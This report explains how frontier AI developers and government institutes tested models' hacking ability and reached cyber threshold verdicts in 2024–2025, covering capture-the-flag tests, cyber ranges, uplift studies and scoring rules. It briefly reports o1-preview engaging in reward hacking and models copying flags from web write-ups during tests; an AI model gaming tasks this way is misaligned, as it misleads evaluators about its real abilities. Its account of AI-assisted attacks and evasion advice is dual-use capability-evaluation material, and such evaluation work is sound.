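# How frontier AI developers reached cyber threshold verdicts in their 2024–2025 model reports

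## What a cyber threshold verdict is and what evidence goes into it

A cyber threshold verdict is an AI developer's published statement of whether a model has reached a level of hacking ability that the developer considers dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind issue these verdicts with their frontier models, which are their most capable general-purpose systems. A model that reaches the threshold needs extra safeguards, such as limits on who may use its hacking abilities or stronger protection of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

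A company defines its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each one requires. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

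Most frameworks use a capability threshold, a written description of something a model could do or help a person do. A developer could instead set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, or on the computing power used in training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, regards capability as a workable compromise because it is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than computing power. Its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or models that carry out a whole attack with no human help.

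Several thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much help that is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that thresholds often leave unclear whether the assumed user is a novice or an expert, though the same model may be far more dangerous when an expert uses it.

Outsiders learn the verdict from the model report, which the developer publishes with the model to give its safety test results. Developers also call this report a system card or model card.

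### From test score to safeguard

OpenAI's 2025 model report for deep research, a version of its o3 model for web research, describes how the company got from test scores to a verdict. Its Preparedness team first ran the tests and compared the scores with "indicators", which link results to possible risk levels. If a score reached an indicator threshold or looked close to it, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, analysed the data further and then decided which level the model had reached. That decision, rather than the score, was the verdict, and it determined the safeguards. Under the framework then in force, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated above Medium after mitigations, and could not continue developing one that still rated above High.

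Much of a verdict depends on choices the developer makes before running any tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written at Pattern Labs, a security testing firm since renamed Irregular, illustrates these choices with an invented case. A decision-maker fears that software developers with no security training who work at a power plant or similar site could use an AI system to attack it. They already know the plant, so skill at researching a target from outside matters little. They lack the skill to move between machines inside the network without detection, so the test should measure that skill in the AI system. The paper's general advice is to look for bottlenecks, the abilities whose absence currently holds attackers back.

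Gekker and colleagues also want experts to be able to agree from the results whether the model is over the threshold, and they want any disagreement about where the threshold lies to happen before testing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a similar standard for risk thresholds: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same determination. This standard is hard to meet when a threshold depends on a word like "significant".

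### What the tests measure and what they leave out

The most common evidence, and the easiest to gather, comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). A CTF is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the solver must recover a hidden string of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Because the string is either right or wrong, a program can grade it. To test its deep research system, OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, which its in-house expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels.

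OpenAI acknowledged that a CTF bears little resemblance to a real operation. The solver gets one well-defined task and a hint, knows that a weakness exists, and runs little or no risk. A real intruder has to chain several weaknesses together over a long operation, evade defences, and find the useful flaw among many useless ones. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark built on end-to-end scenarios, found that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Solutions to public challenges are also often published, and in many runs deep research found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in write-ups on the web.

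A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which the model must carry out a whole multi-step attack on an emulated computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The range also records how far each attempt gets, so it gives information even when no attempt succeeds. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

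Harder ranges have since closed part of that gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from an ordinary company's network, including the lack of cloud identity services and real users, and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

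CTFs and ranges of this kind test a model working alone. Thresholds about helping people concern uplift, which is how much access to a model improves what a human attacker can do or lowers the cost of doing it. An uplift study measures this on human volunteers. Meta ran an early one in 2024 on its Llama 3 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes how 62 employees, half of them offensive security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine and then an hour on a different challenge with the model as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported insignificant uplift for both the experts and the non-experts. Because the session with the model always came second, practice or fatigue could have hidden or mimicked an effect.

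A later trial avoided that problem by assigning people at random. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study for AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models from 2025 and the other half no access. On the easiest of three attack chains, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants. However, the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of those with AI access also had requests refused, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on, whereas Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, concern what a model could do without them.

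The finding was soon out of date. Four weeks after the trial was published, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour using newer models. The instructions it was given required no real security knowledge, and the total cost was less than $20. This was not an uplift study, because it had no group of human participants to compare. Still, challenges that participants in the trial could not solve in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot are now within reach of a novice who can install the agent.

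### Elicitation and repeated attempts

A test result also depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and training that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Elicitation methods have no common standard, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes different developers' scores hard to compare.

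The number of attempts deserves its own arithmetic, because model reports handle it in different ways. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Testers run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. For that task,

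pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Averaging over all tasks gives the score for the test.

Suppose a model solves a task once in 16 runs. At k = 12, C(15, 12) is 455 and C(16, 12) is 1,820, so the fraction is 0.25 and the task counts as 0.75, which is the chance that the 12 runs drawn include the single success. At k = 1 the same task counts as 1/16, or about 0.06. A second success in the 16 runs would raise the pass@12 figure to 0.95. Computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the success rate p gives only 0.54 in the single-success case, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

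This case is close to actual practice. For deep research, OpenAI ran each of its challenges 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which doesn't make clear whether it used this formula. If the phrase means the twelve most successful runs, a single success in the 16 runs would give a challenge a score of 1. With web browsing on, deep research solved 70% of the professional challenges at pass@12, far more than the 29.6% it solved at pass@1.

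Whether pass@1 or pass@k is the better measure depends on the attacker's situation. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that already knows what counts as success picks the best of k samples. An attacker looking for a flaw in his own copy of a program has something like that oracle, since he can try twelve times and see what works. On a live network, pass@1 is the better guide because each failed try may alert the defenders.

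### How several scores become one verdict

No single test covers a whole threshold, so a developer needs an aggregation rule, a way to combine several results into one verdict. The rule may be written down, or a reader may have to infer it. There are five main possibilities:

- The model reaches the threshold only if it passes every test.
- Passing any one test is enough.
- The weakest link decides: the developer divides an attack into the stages it needs, and the model is only as dangerous as its ability at its worst stage.
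- A weighted score adds the results up, with more weight for the tests that matter more.
- Experts look at all the evidence and judge the whole.

The choice can reverse the outcome. For example, a hypothetical model might score 80 on CTFs that involve known types of flaw, 30 on finding unknown flaws in real software, and 60 on a cyber range that starts inside the network, with a pass mark of 50 on each.

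| Aggregation rule | Working | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Every test | 30 is below 50 | No |
| Any one test | 80 is above 50 | Yes |
| Weakest link, if a known flaw is enough to break in | The lower of 80 and 60 is 60 | Yes |
| Weakest link, if breaking in takes an unknown flaw | The lower of 30 and 60 is 30 | No |
| Weighted score, equal weights | (80 + 30 + 60) / 3 = 57 | Yes |
| Weighted score, 60% on unknown flaws, 20% on each other test | 16 + 18 + 12 = 46 | No |
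| Expert judgement | Depends on the experts' reasons | Either |

As the paired rows show, stating the rule is not always enough to determine the verdict. Someone also has to decide what kind of target the attacker faces, or how much weight to give each test. Experts could defend either answer here. One might discount the range score because nobody was defending the network, and another might argue that better elicitation would raise the 30.

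The rule also determines how adding a test affects the verdict. If the model must pass every test, another test can only make a verdict of "reached" less likely, and a single very hard one can delay it for a long time. If one pass is enough, another test can only make that verdict more likely. OpenAI's current High threshold for cyber requires either of two abilities, but this doesn't settle how many tests a model must pass to show one of them.

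In practice, developers reach their verdicts mainly by expert judgement. The Frontier Model Forum recommends weighing the accumulated evidence as a whole and admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. That is reasonable in a young field, but it means readers cannot tell from the scores alone why a developer reached its verdict.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

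Success in a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. A model that completes a task without looking up the answer has shown that it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure does not establish an upper bound, because a better prompt, a larger budget or further training might have produced a success. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own results.

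A developer may be in one of three positions. It may have shown that the model has the capability. It may have ruled the capability out, which requires both a low score and some reason to think that no likely attacker would get much more out of the model than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle for misuse by humans, since testers only need to outdo the attackers, but they doubt that current testing achieves it. The third possibility is that the tests neither demonstrate the capability nor give good grounds for ruling it out. A cautious company will then apply the safeguards anyway, while another may publish "not reached" on the same evidence.

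AISI kept these positions separate in its April 2026 statements on Mythos Preview. It said the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended systems. The model also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which deals with industrial control technology. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

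## 2024: the first written thresholds and the first verdicts

OpenAI published its first written cyber thresholds on 18 December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework set four levels of risk in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI described the levels as speculative estimates that it expected to refine. The cybersecurity levels were as follows.

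| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Any help it gives with attacks matters only for non-programming work, such as translation or data analysis, and it cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an operation |
| Medium | It makes operators more productive by an efficiency threshold, "e.g. >2x time saved", on key tasks in an attack |
| High | With tools and no human intervention, it finds high-value exploits against hardened targets and develops proofs of concept; or, given a detailed strategy, it carries out such operations from end to end |
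| Critical | With tools and no human intervention, it finds and develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

An exploit is a technique or code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Hardened targets are systems with strong protections.

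OpenAI defined Medium by how much time a model saves human operators, giving a factor of two only as an example. The tasks it listed were turning a known exploit into an attack, attacking a system without seeing its inner workings, moving through a network towards a goal, identifying valuable information, remaining undetected, and reacting to defences. OpenAI reasoned that few people have the skill to carry out an attack, which usually comes from experience, so a model that speeds up or replaces a professional would make attacks better or more numerous.

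High and Critical are defined instead by what the model can do with no human involved. A model could therefore save operators more and more time without coming closer to the definition of High. Read literally, the definitions also leave a gap between Low and Medium. A model that cuts a third off the time an operator needs to turn a known exploit into an attack is helping with programming, so it is no longer Low, but the time saved falls short of the example figure for Medium.

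OpenAI also gave an illustrative sketch of the evidence that might support a Low rating. Two of its four sample cyber tests measured uplift, as the definition of Medium calls for, by comparing people working with and without a model. In one, security professionals looked for bugs on misconfigured web servers, and in the other, participants in a hacking challenge used a version of ChatGPT that could run commands. The other two tests compared the model with humans on multiple-choice questions about attacks, and with commercial tools at making sense of deliberately obscured code. OpenAI printed "X%" in place of the pass marks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* but found it "very vague" in several places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high.

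The framework was more specific about who decides. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report every month. OpenAI's leadership would appoint the members of a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which would assess each case and recommend what to do. The leadership would make the final decision, with or without the SAG's participation, and the board of directors could reverse it.

### GPT-4o

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a cyber test with no human participants. OpenAI gave the model 172 capture-the-flag challenges in web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. In each attempt, GPT-4o had up to 30 rounds of tool use in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Given ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often started sensibly and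 corrected mistakes in its code, but then stuck with a failing strategy, missed a key insight, or printed files so large that they filled its context window.

The SAG recommended a rating of Low. OpenAI explained in one sentence that GPT-4o did not advance "real world vulnerability exploitation" enough to meet the Medium threshold. This explanation covers exploitation, which is only part of the list of tasks under Medium, and does not mention operators' time.

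The difference matters because a model can save a lot of time without being able to finish anything alone. An operator might need ten hours to turn a known exploit into a working attack, but only four with a model that drafts code and explains error messages. He would then work two and a half times as fast, which is above the example figure for Medium. The same model would score zero on every CTF if it always failed at the last step when working alone.

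In OpenAI's defence, a model that solves 1% of professional challenges in ten attempts probably doesn't double an expert's speed at exploitation. But this infers one kind of ability from another, and OpenAI did not state the inference. The inference is even weaker for the other tasks on the list, such as remaining undetected, which a CTF hardly tests.

The cyber section of OpenAI's GPT-4o report has no human comparison and mentions no threshold set in advance, though OpenAI used human participants elsewhere in the report. For biology, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version trained not to refuse. For persuasion, it surveyed more than 3,800 people about the voice model and judged the results against thresholds it had registered in advance. GPT-4o's text marginally crossed the Medium threshold.

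### o1-preview and o1

The o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, did better on CTFs, so it mattered more where the Medium threshold was set. OpenAI's September 2024 *o1 system card* covered two early models in the series, o1-preview and o1-mini, and described the procedure the company later used for deep research.

Indicators linked test scores to the four levels. The SAG decided which level applied, looking more closely at any score that met or approached an indicator threshold. OpenAI published this procedure but not the scores that corresponded to each level. It also did not mention the leadership's part in the verdict, though the framework gave the leadership the final decision. The leadership may have accepted what the SAG proposed.

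The test for the o1 series consisted of more than 100 CTFs, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts per challenge. OpenAI's in-house expert selected challenges that required at least two steps of exploitation and that nobody could solve by copying a textbook example. OpenAI waived this requirement for the high-school set and did not use that set in any risk evaluation, so only the collegiate and professional scores counted toward the verdict. By August 2025 it had stopped reporting high-school scores, explaining in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the challenges were too easy to provide much information about risk.

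OpenAI's reports on the three releases give these scores. The first row is at pass@10 and the others are at pass@12.

| Model | Reported with | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-mini | o1-preview | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | o1-preview | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | o1-preview | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
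| o1-preview, scored again | o1 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final version | o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

Every model in the table received a cyber rating of Low. In its o1 model report of 5 December, OpenAI (2024) gave the same kind of reason as before: o1 did not advance real-world exploitation enough to indicate Medium risk. OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

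OpenAI kept o1-preview's rating at Low even though its CTF scores rose between the two sets of results. OpenAI said the new results differed "slightly" because it had updated its method, but o1-preview went from solving no collegiate challenges to solving a quarter of them, and its professional score more than doubled. OpenAI did not say what it had changed. The rating may have stayed the same because the indicator threshold was well above both sets of scores, because OpenAI moved the threshold along with the method, or because the SAG relied mainly on its own judgement. OpenAI published no cut-off score, so readers cannot tell which.

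It was also unclear what a success meant. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organizers had not foreseen. For one challenge, the organizers had expected an advanced programming technique, but the model solved it with a simple one. OpenAI also saw o1-preview engage in "reward hacking", in which a model reaches the goal of a badly specified or broken task by an easier route. Such successes make it harder to measure a particular skill, but they may still count when judging danger, since a real attacker would take shortcuts too.

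A Medium rating in cybersecurity would not have changed o1's overall rating or prevented its release. OpenAI set a model's overall risk at the highest level it reached in any area, o1 was already Medium for persuasion and CBRN threats, and models rated Medium could be released. But a Medium in cybersecurity might have led to more safeguards against hacking, because OpenAI said it had focused its strengthened safeguards on CBRN and persuasion after the risk in those areas rose to Medium.

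### The dispute over the o1 tests

Mowshowitz at first blamed the tests for o1's scores on cybersecurity and autonomy, which he did not believe showed the best the model could do. He then learned that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he called the cyber result "completely obsolete" and complained that OpenAI had released one model with test results for another. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had publicly confirmed that the preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon argued that these tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

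The complaint was partly unfair, because OpenAI had written on 5 December that its preparedness tests used a "near-final" version of the model and that the numbers for the released version might vary. This was easy to miss because the report called the tested model simply "o1". On 19 December OpenAI explained that the risk tests had used the near-final checkpoint, and that the released model had the same base model with small improvements in following instructions and formats. OpenAI had determined that the earlier results still applied.

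OpenAI's own numbers give some reason to doubt that. Three months earlier, the final o1-preview had scored higher than a near-final version, 7.3% against 2.5% on the professional challenges and 43% against 26.7% on the high-school ones, a gain OpenAI called nontrivial. And if o1 scored below o1-preview mainly because it was worse at following instructions, a version that followed them better should have scored higher. The released o1 was therefore probably better at hacking than the tested version. That doesn't make it Medium, but to support a Low rating, OpenAI needed either a new test or an argument that the likely gain was too small to matter.

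Mowshowitz also objected to the elicitation, pointing to METR's tests of o1 on long tasks for AI agents. METR judged that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, and a little tailoring of the surrounding software had already raised performance a good deal. Mowshowitz suspected the same problem in OpenAI's cyber tests and would not have been surprised if o1 belonged at Medium, though High would have surprised him. This evidence is indirect, because METR used its own software and different tasks, and OpenAI, unlike METR, knew how it had trained the model to use tools.

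OpenAI said it had aimed to test the "worst known case" for o1, using special training, prompts and scaffolding, but warned that the results were only a lower bound on what the model could do. Mowshowitz quoted this passage and agreed with it, but argued that calling a model safe requires an upper bound. The cyber scores that OpenAI quoted for o1 came from the version with safety training, although the framework also asked for tests on models without safeguards. For o1-preview, OpenAI reported that the two kinds of model did about equally well, but it did not say this in its cyber discussion of o1.

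### The tests by the US and UK institutes

Two government bodies, AISI (then called the UK AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart, had also tested o1 and shared their first findings with OpenAI before the model's release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its model report but left out the results, which the institutes published that month. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* announced the results on the website of NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute.

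US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran cyber tests. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs from four professional-level competitions, and allowed each model ten attempts of up to 100 messages. At pass@10, o1 solved 45% of the challenges. The next best models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and o1-preview, each solved 35%. The standard errors were about eight points on each score, so o1's lead could be due to chance, although it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

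Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge. None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges where this took more than 75 minutes.

These scores are much higher than OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 13% of its professional challenges and GPT-4o solved 1%, while a later version of GPT-4o solved 27.5% of Cybench. The two sets are not equivalent, because Cybench includes challenges that a human team solved within minutes, while OpenAI had screened out the simplest kind. Both are nevertheless called professional-level CTFs, so a cut-off score would mean little unless the set of challenges was also specified.

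The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which made it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. Its experts graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. At the level of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, o1 solved 79% at pass@10 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. The next level was an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Claude solved 46% at this level, while o1's score is 46% in the report's summary and 36% in its detailed results. The detailed results refer to 13 tasks, of which six would be 46%, but no whole number of tasks would be 36%. On either figure, the institute considered o1 to be within the margin of error of the best comparison models.

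In tests of planning and carrying out multi-step attacks, o1 completed non-expert tasks but failed all harder ones. The institute drew no strong conclusions from this because it had not designed the tests to cover that ability thoroughly. Only two of its tasks were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state-backed team.

One of the institute's observations concerns the kind of ability that defines Medium, which OpenAI's CTF scores do not measure. In additional testing, o1-preview could warn users when a technique it recommended might set off security alerts, and could advise them on avoiding this. The institute thought o1 could probably do the same. This is help with remaining undetected, which was on OpenAI's list of key tasks. The observation does not establish Medium either, because the institute did not measure how much time such advice saves.

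Like OpenAI, the institutes were cautious about the limits of their work. The early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they had to adapt their software to it during a short period of access. AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities and wanted to run uplift studies with human participants in future. Both institutes said their results did not indicate whether the model was safe to release.

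### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google tested its models for hacking ability before it had a threshold to compare the results with. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes CTFs in which the models could run commands on a computer. The strongest models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Google also tested whether the models could recognize security fixes and spot vulnerabilities in source code. In March 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a broader set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models but flagged early warning signs.

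Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and set two for cybersecurity. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security. It would reach the enablement level if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

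Google DeepMind's autonomy and enablement levels separate two questions that OpenAI had put on one scale. CTFs and cyber ranges are natural evidence for the autonomy level but only indirect evidence for the enablement level, as they are for OpenAI's Medium level. Google DeepMind also planned "early warning evaluations", with a pass condition meant to signal that a model might reach a CCL before the next round of testing. OpenAI's procedure also allowed a score to prompt action before a model reached a threshold, but Google DeepMind explicitly tied its warning to the time between tests.

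Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 assigned each model a single AI Safety Level (ASL), with no separate scale for cybersecurity. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without a language model, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic included cyber tests in its assessments of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept both at ASL-2.

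US AISI and UK AISI's report on o1 provides an outside check on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cyber ability, because the institutes tested two versions of it for comparison. The June version solved 32.5% of Cybench at pass@10, and the October version solved 35%. On the British challenges, the October version solved a vulnerability exploitation task that o1 failed, at practitioner level, meaning three to ten years of experience. The institutes warned against using their figures to rank models, because their software may have suited some models better than others. With that caveat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 look about equally capable at hacking. Their developers had assessed them against very different thresholds. OpenAI's Medium concerned how much time a model saves an operator, while Anthropic's ASL-3 covered catastrophic misuse of any kind.

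## February to April 2025: OpenAI's Medium verdict and its new High threshold

OpenAI rated one more model, o3-mini, Low in cybersecurity before it issued its first Medium. Released on 31 January 2025, o3-mini was a small, fast reasoning model that was particularly good at coding. OpenAI gave it much the same capture-the-flag (CTF) test as the o1 series, again with 12 attempts at each challenge (OpenAI, 2025). The model solved 61% of the high-school challenges, 21% of the collegiate ones and 21% of the professional ones.

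The professional score was the highest OpenAI had published so far, but only five points above the 16% last reported for o1-preview, and o3-mini did slightly worse than o1-preview on the collegiate set. As usual, OpenAI explained the rating by saying that the model did not advance real-world exploitation enough to indicate Medium risk. It also warned that the older scores came from a slightly different set of challenges, because it had since fixed bugs in less than 10% of them.

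### The first Medium

The Medium verdict came 25 days later, with deep research, OpenAI's web-research system. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 82% of the high-school challenges, 55% of the collegiate ones and 47% of the professional ones without browsing, and 92%, 91% and 70% with browsing. OpenAI wrote that both sets of scores met its indicator threshold for Medium but not the one for High. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) classified the model as Medium in cybersecurity and in the other three risk areas.

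OpenAI reversed its earlier wording and said that deep research did advance real-world exploitation enough to indicate Medium risk. The framework still defined Medium by how much time a model saves human operators, and OpenAI still reported no test that timed them. The missing test matters less here than for the Low ratings, because a model that solves nearly half of a set of professional challenges by itself would very likely speed up a person working on similar problems.

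Despite the rating, OpenAI did not believe that releasing the model posed a significant risk to the general public. It cited the differences between CTFs and real operations described above, and added that the path through a challenge is linear, whereas an intruder must use what they learn about a network to decide what to do next. Most challenges also cover only a small part of one of the skills an operation requires, so solving them does not show that a model can coordinate a whole operation.

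That is a fair argument, but it also means that OpenAI could not determine from CTFs alone when a model had become able to run an operation. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because it announced that it would expand its CTF library, write small challenges that imitate specific behaviours from MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' techniques), and build a cyber range. The range would let it test models on whole operations, such as stealing intellectual property or deploying ransomware.

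The Medium rating changed little in practice. OpenAI could still release the model. It wrote that the advance called for more evaluation, monitoring and mitigation, but the main cyber safeguard it listed was monitoring for serious threats and actively working to disrupt high-priority adversaries, which it had already introduced with o3-mini, a model it rated Low. The next release, GPT-4.5, came out two days later. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time but not one of its reasoning models, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates it Low for cybersecurity.

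### Answers found on the web

Web access seemed to raise deep research's score on the professional challenges from 47% to 70%, but much of that gain came from contamination, in which a model gets credit for finding an answer instead of working it out. Developers usually prevent contamination by keeping test material out of the training data, but this doesn't help if the model can search the web during the test.

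Contamination could be less obvious than a copied flag, since the model could come across part of a solution or the challenge's source code without looking for it. OpenAI did not count it as contamination when the model searched for a solution but found only write-ups of different challenges.

To measure the effect, OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or flags for the challenge it was working on. It reported the results at pass@1 instead of pass@12 because some challenges no longer had 12 valid runs.

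| Challenges | All runs with browsing | After removing contaminated runs |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's cyber capabilities.

OpenAI did not say how many runs it removed, but the scores imply a minimum. The fewest removals are needed if the model succeeded in every run that OpenAI took out. Let f be the share of professional runs removed. Then

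f × 100% + (1 − f) × 17.7% = 29.6%,

which makes f about 14%. So the model found a hint or a flag in at least one professional run in seven. The same calculation gives 29% for the collegiate challenges. Both figures are approximate, because they assume that every run counts equally towards the average.

Removing the contaminated runs, instead of repeating them without the hints, could bias the score in either direction. Some of those runs might have succeeded anyway, in which case 17.7% is too low. But if the model looked for hints mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are disproportionately easy ones, and 17.7% is too high. The offline scores avoid this problem. OpenAI checked that every challenge could still be solved without the web and downloaded any necessary software in advance.

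Testing with browsing on makes sense because real attackers search the web too. A working exploit for a well-known flaw may already be public, and a model that finds and uses it is helping the attacker. But a flag copied from the web shouldn't count as a success, since nobody publishes the answer to an attack on a particular company's network.

Contamination did not decide the verdict. Deep research met the Medium indicator offline, and it missed the High one even when OpenAI counted the contaminated runs. The 70% score is hard to interpret, however, because OpenAI gave no corrected version. Contamination may have raised it by more than the pass@1 figures suggest, since at pass@12 a single lucky search can be enough to solve a challenge.

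### Where the cut-offs could have been

OpenAI did not publish the score that corresponded to either indicator threshold, but a reader can try to work out a range. Suppose that each level had one cut-off, and that OpenAI applied it to the professional score at pass@12. OpenAI rated o3-mini Low at 21%, while deep research met the Medium indicator at 47% and missed the High one at 70%. It would follow that

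21% < Medium cut-off ≤ 47%, and High cut-off > 70%.

The lower limit of 21% is the least certain of these numbers because OpenAI reported only the verdict for o3-mini. The SAG could have seen a score above the Medium indicator, looked more closely and still settled on Low. For deep research, OpenAI stated that the scores met one indicator threshold and missed the other.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI used a cut-off on professional challenges. OpenAI wrote that it compared the pass@12 results with the framework's thresholds. It did not use the high-school set in risk evaluations, and deep research solved 91% of the collegiate challenges without reaching High, so a High cut-off based on the collegiate set alone would have had to be above 91%. Two months later, OpenAI referred specifically to professional challenges in explaining why o3 was not High.

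But the assumption could be wrong. OpenAI may have required a minimum score on the collegiate and professional sets together, or used an average of the two. It may also have scored the two models differently. Its description of pass@12 for deep research is unclear, and one success in 16 runs may have been enough, whereas o3-mini had only 12 attempts. In that case, deep research's 47% is not directly comparable to o3-mini's 21%.

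Scores on the professional set also depend partly on chance, because the set was only part of a collection of just over 100 challenges. If it had 40 challenges, for example, a score of 47% would have a standard error of about eight points from the choice of challenges alone. OpenAI's confidence intervals, which were for pass@1, covered only how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same challenges. OpenAI acknowledged that this can understate the uncertainty for small sets.

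Perhaps no CTF score alone would have been enough for High. OpenAI had just argued that CTFs don't show whether a model can coordinate a complex operation, so even a model that solved every challenge might have stayed at Medium until it also succeeded on a cyber range.

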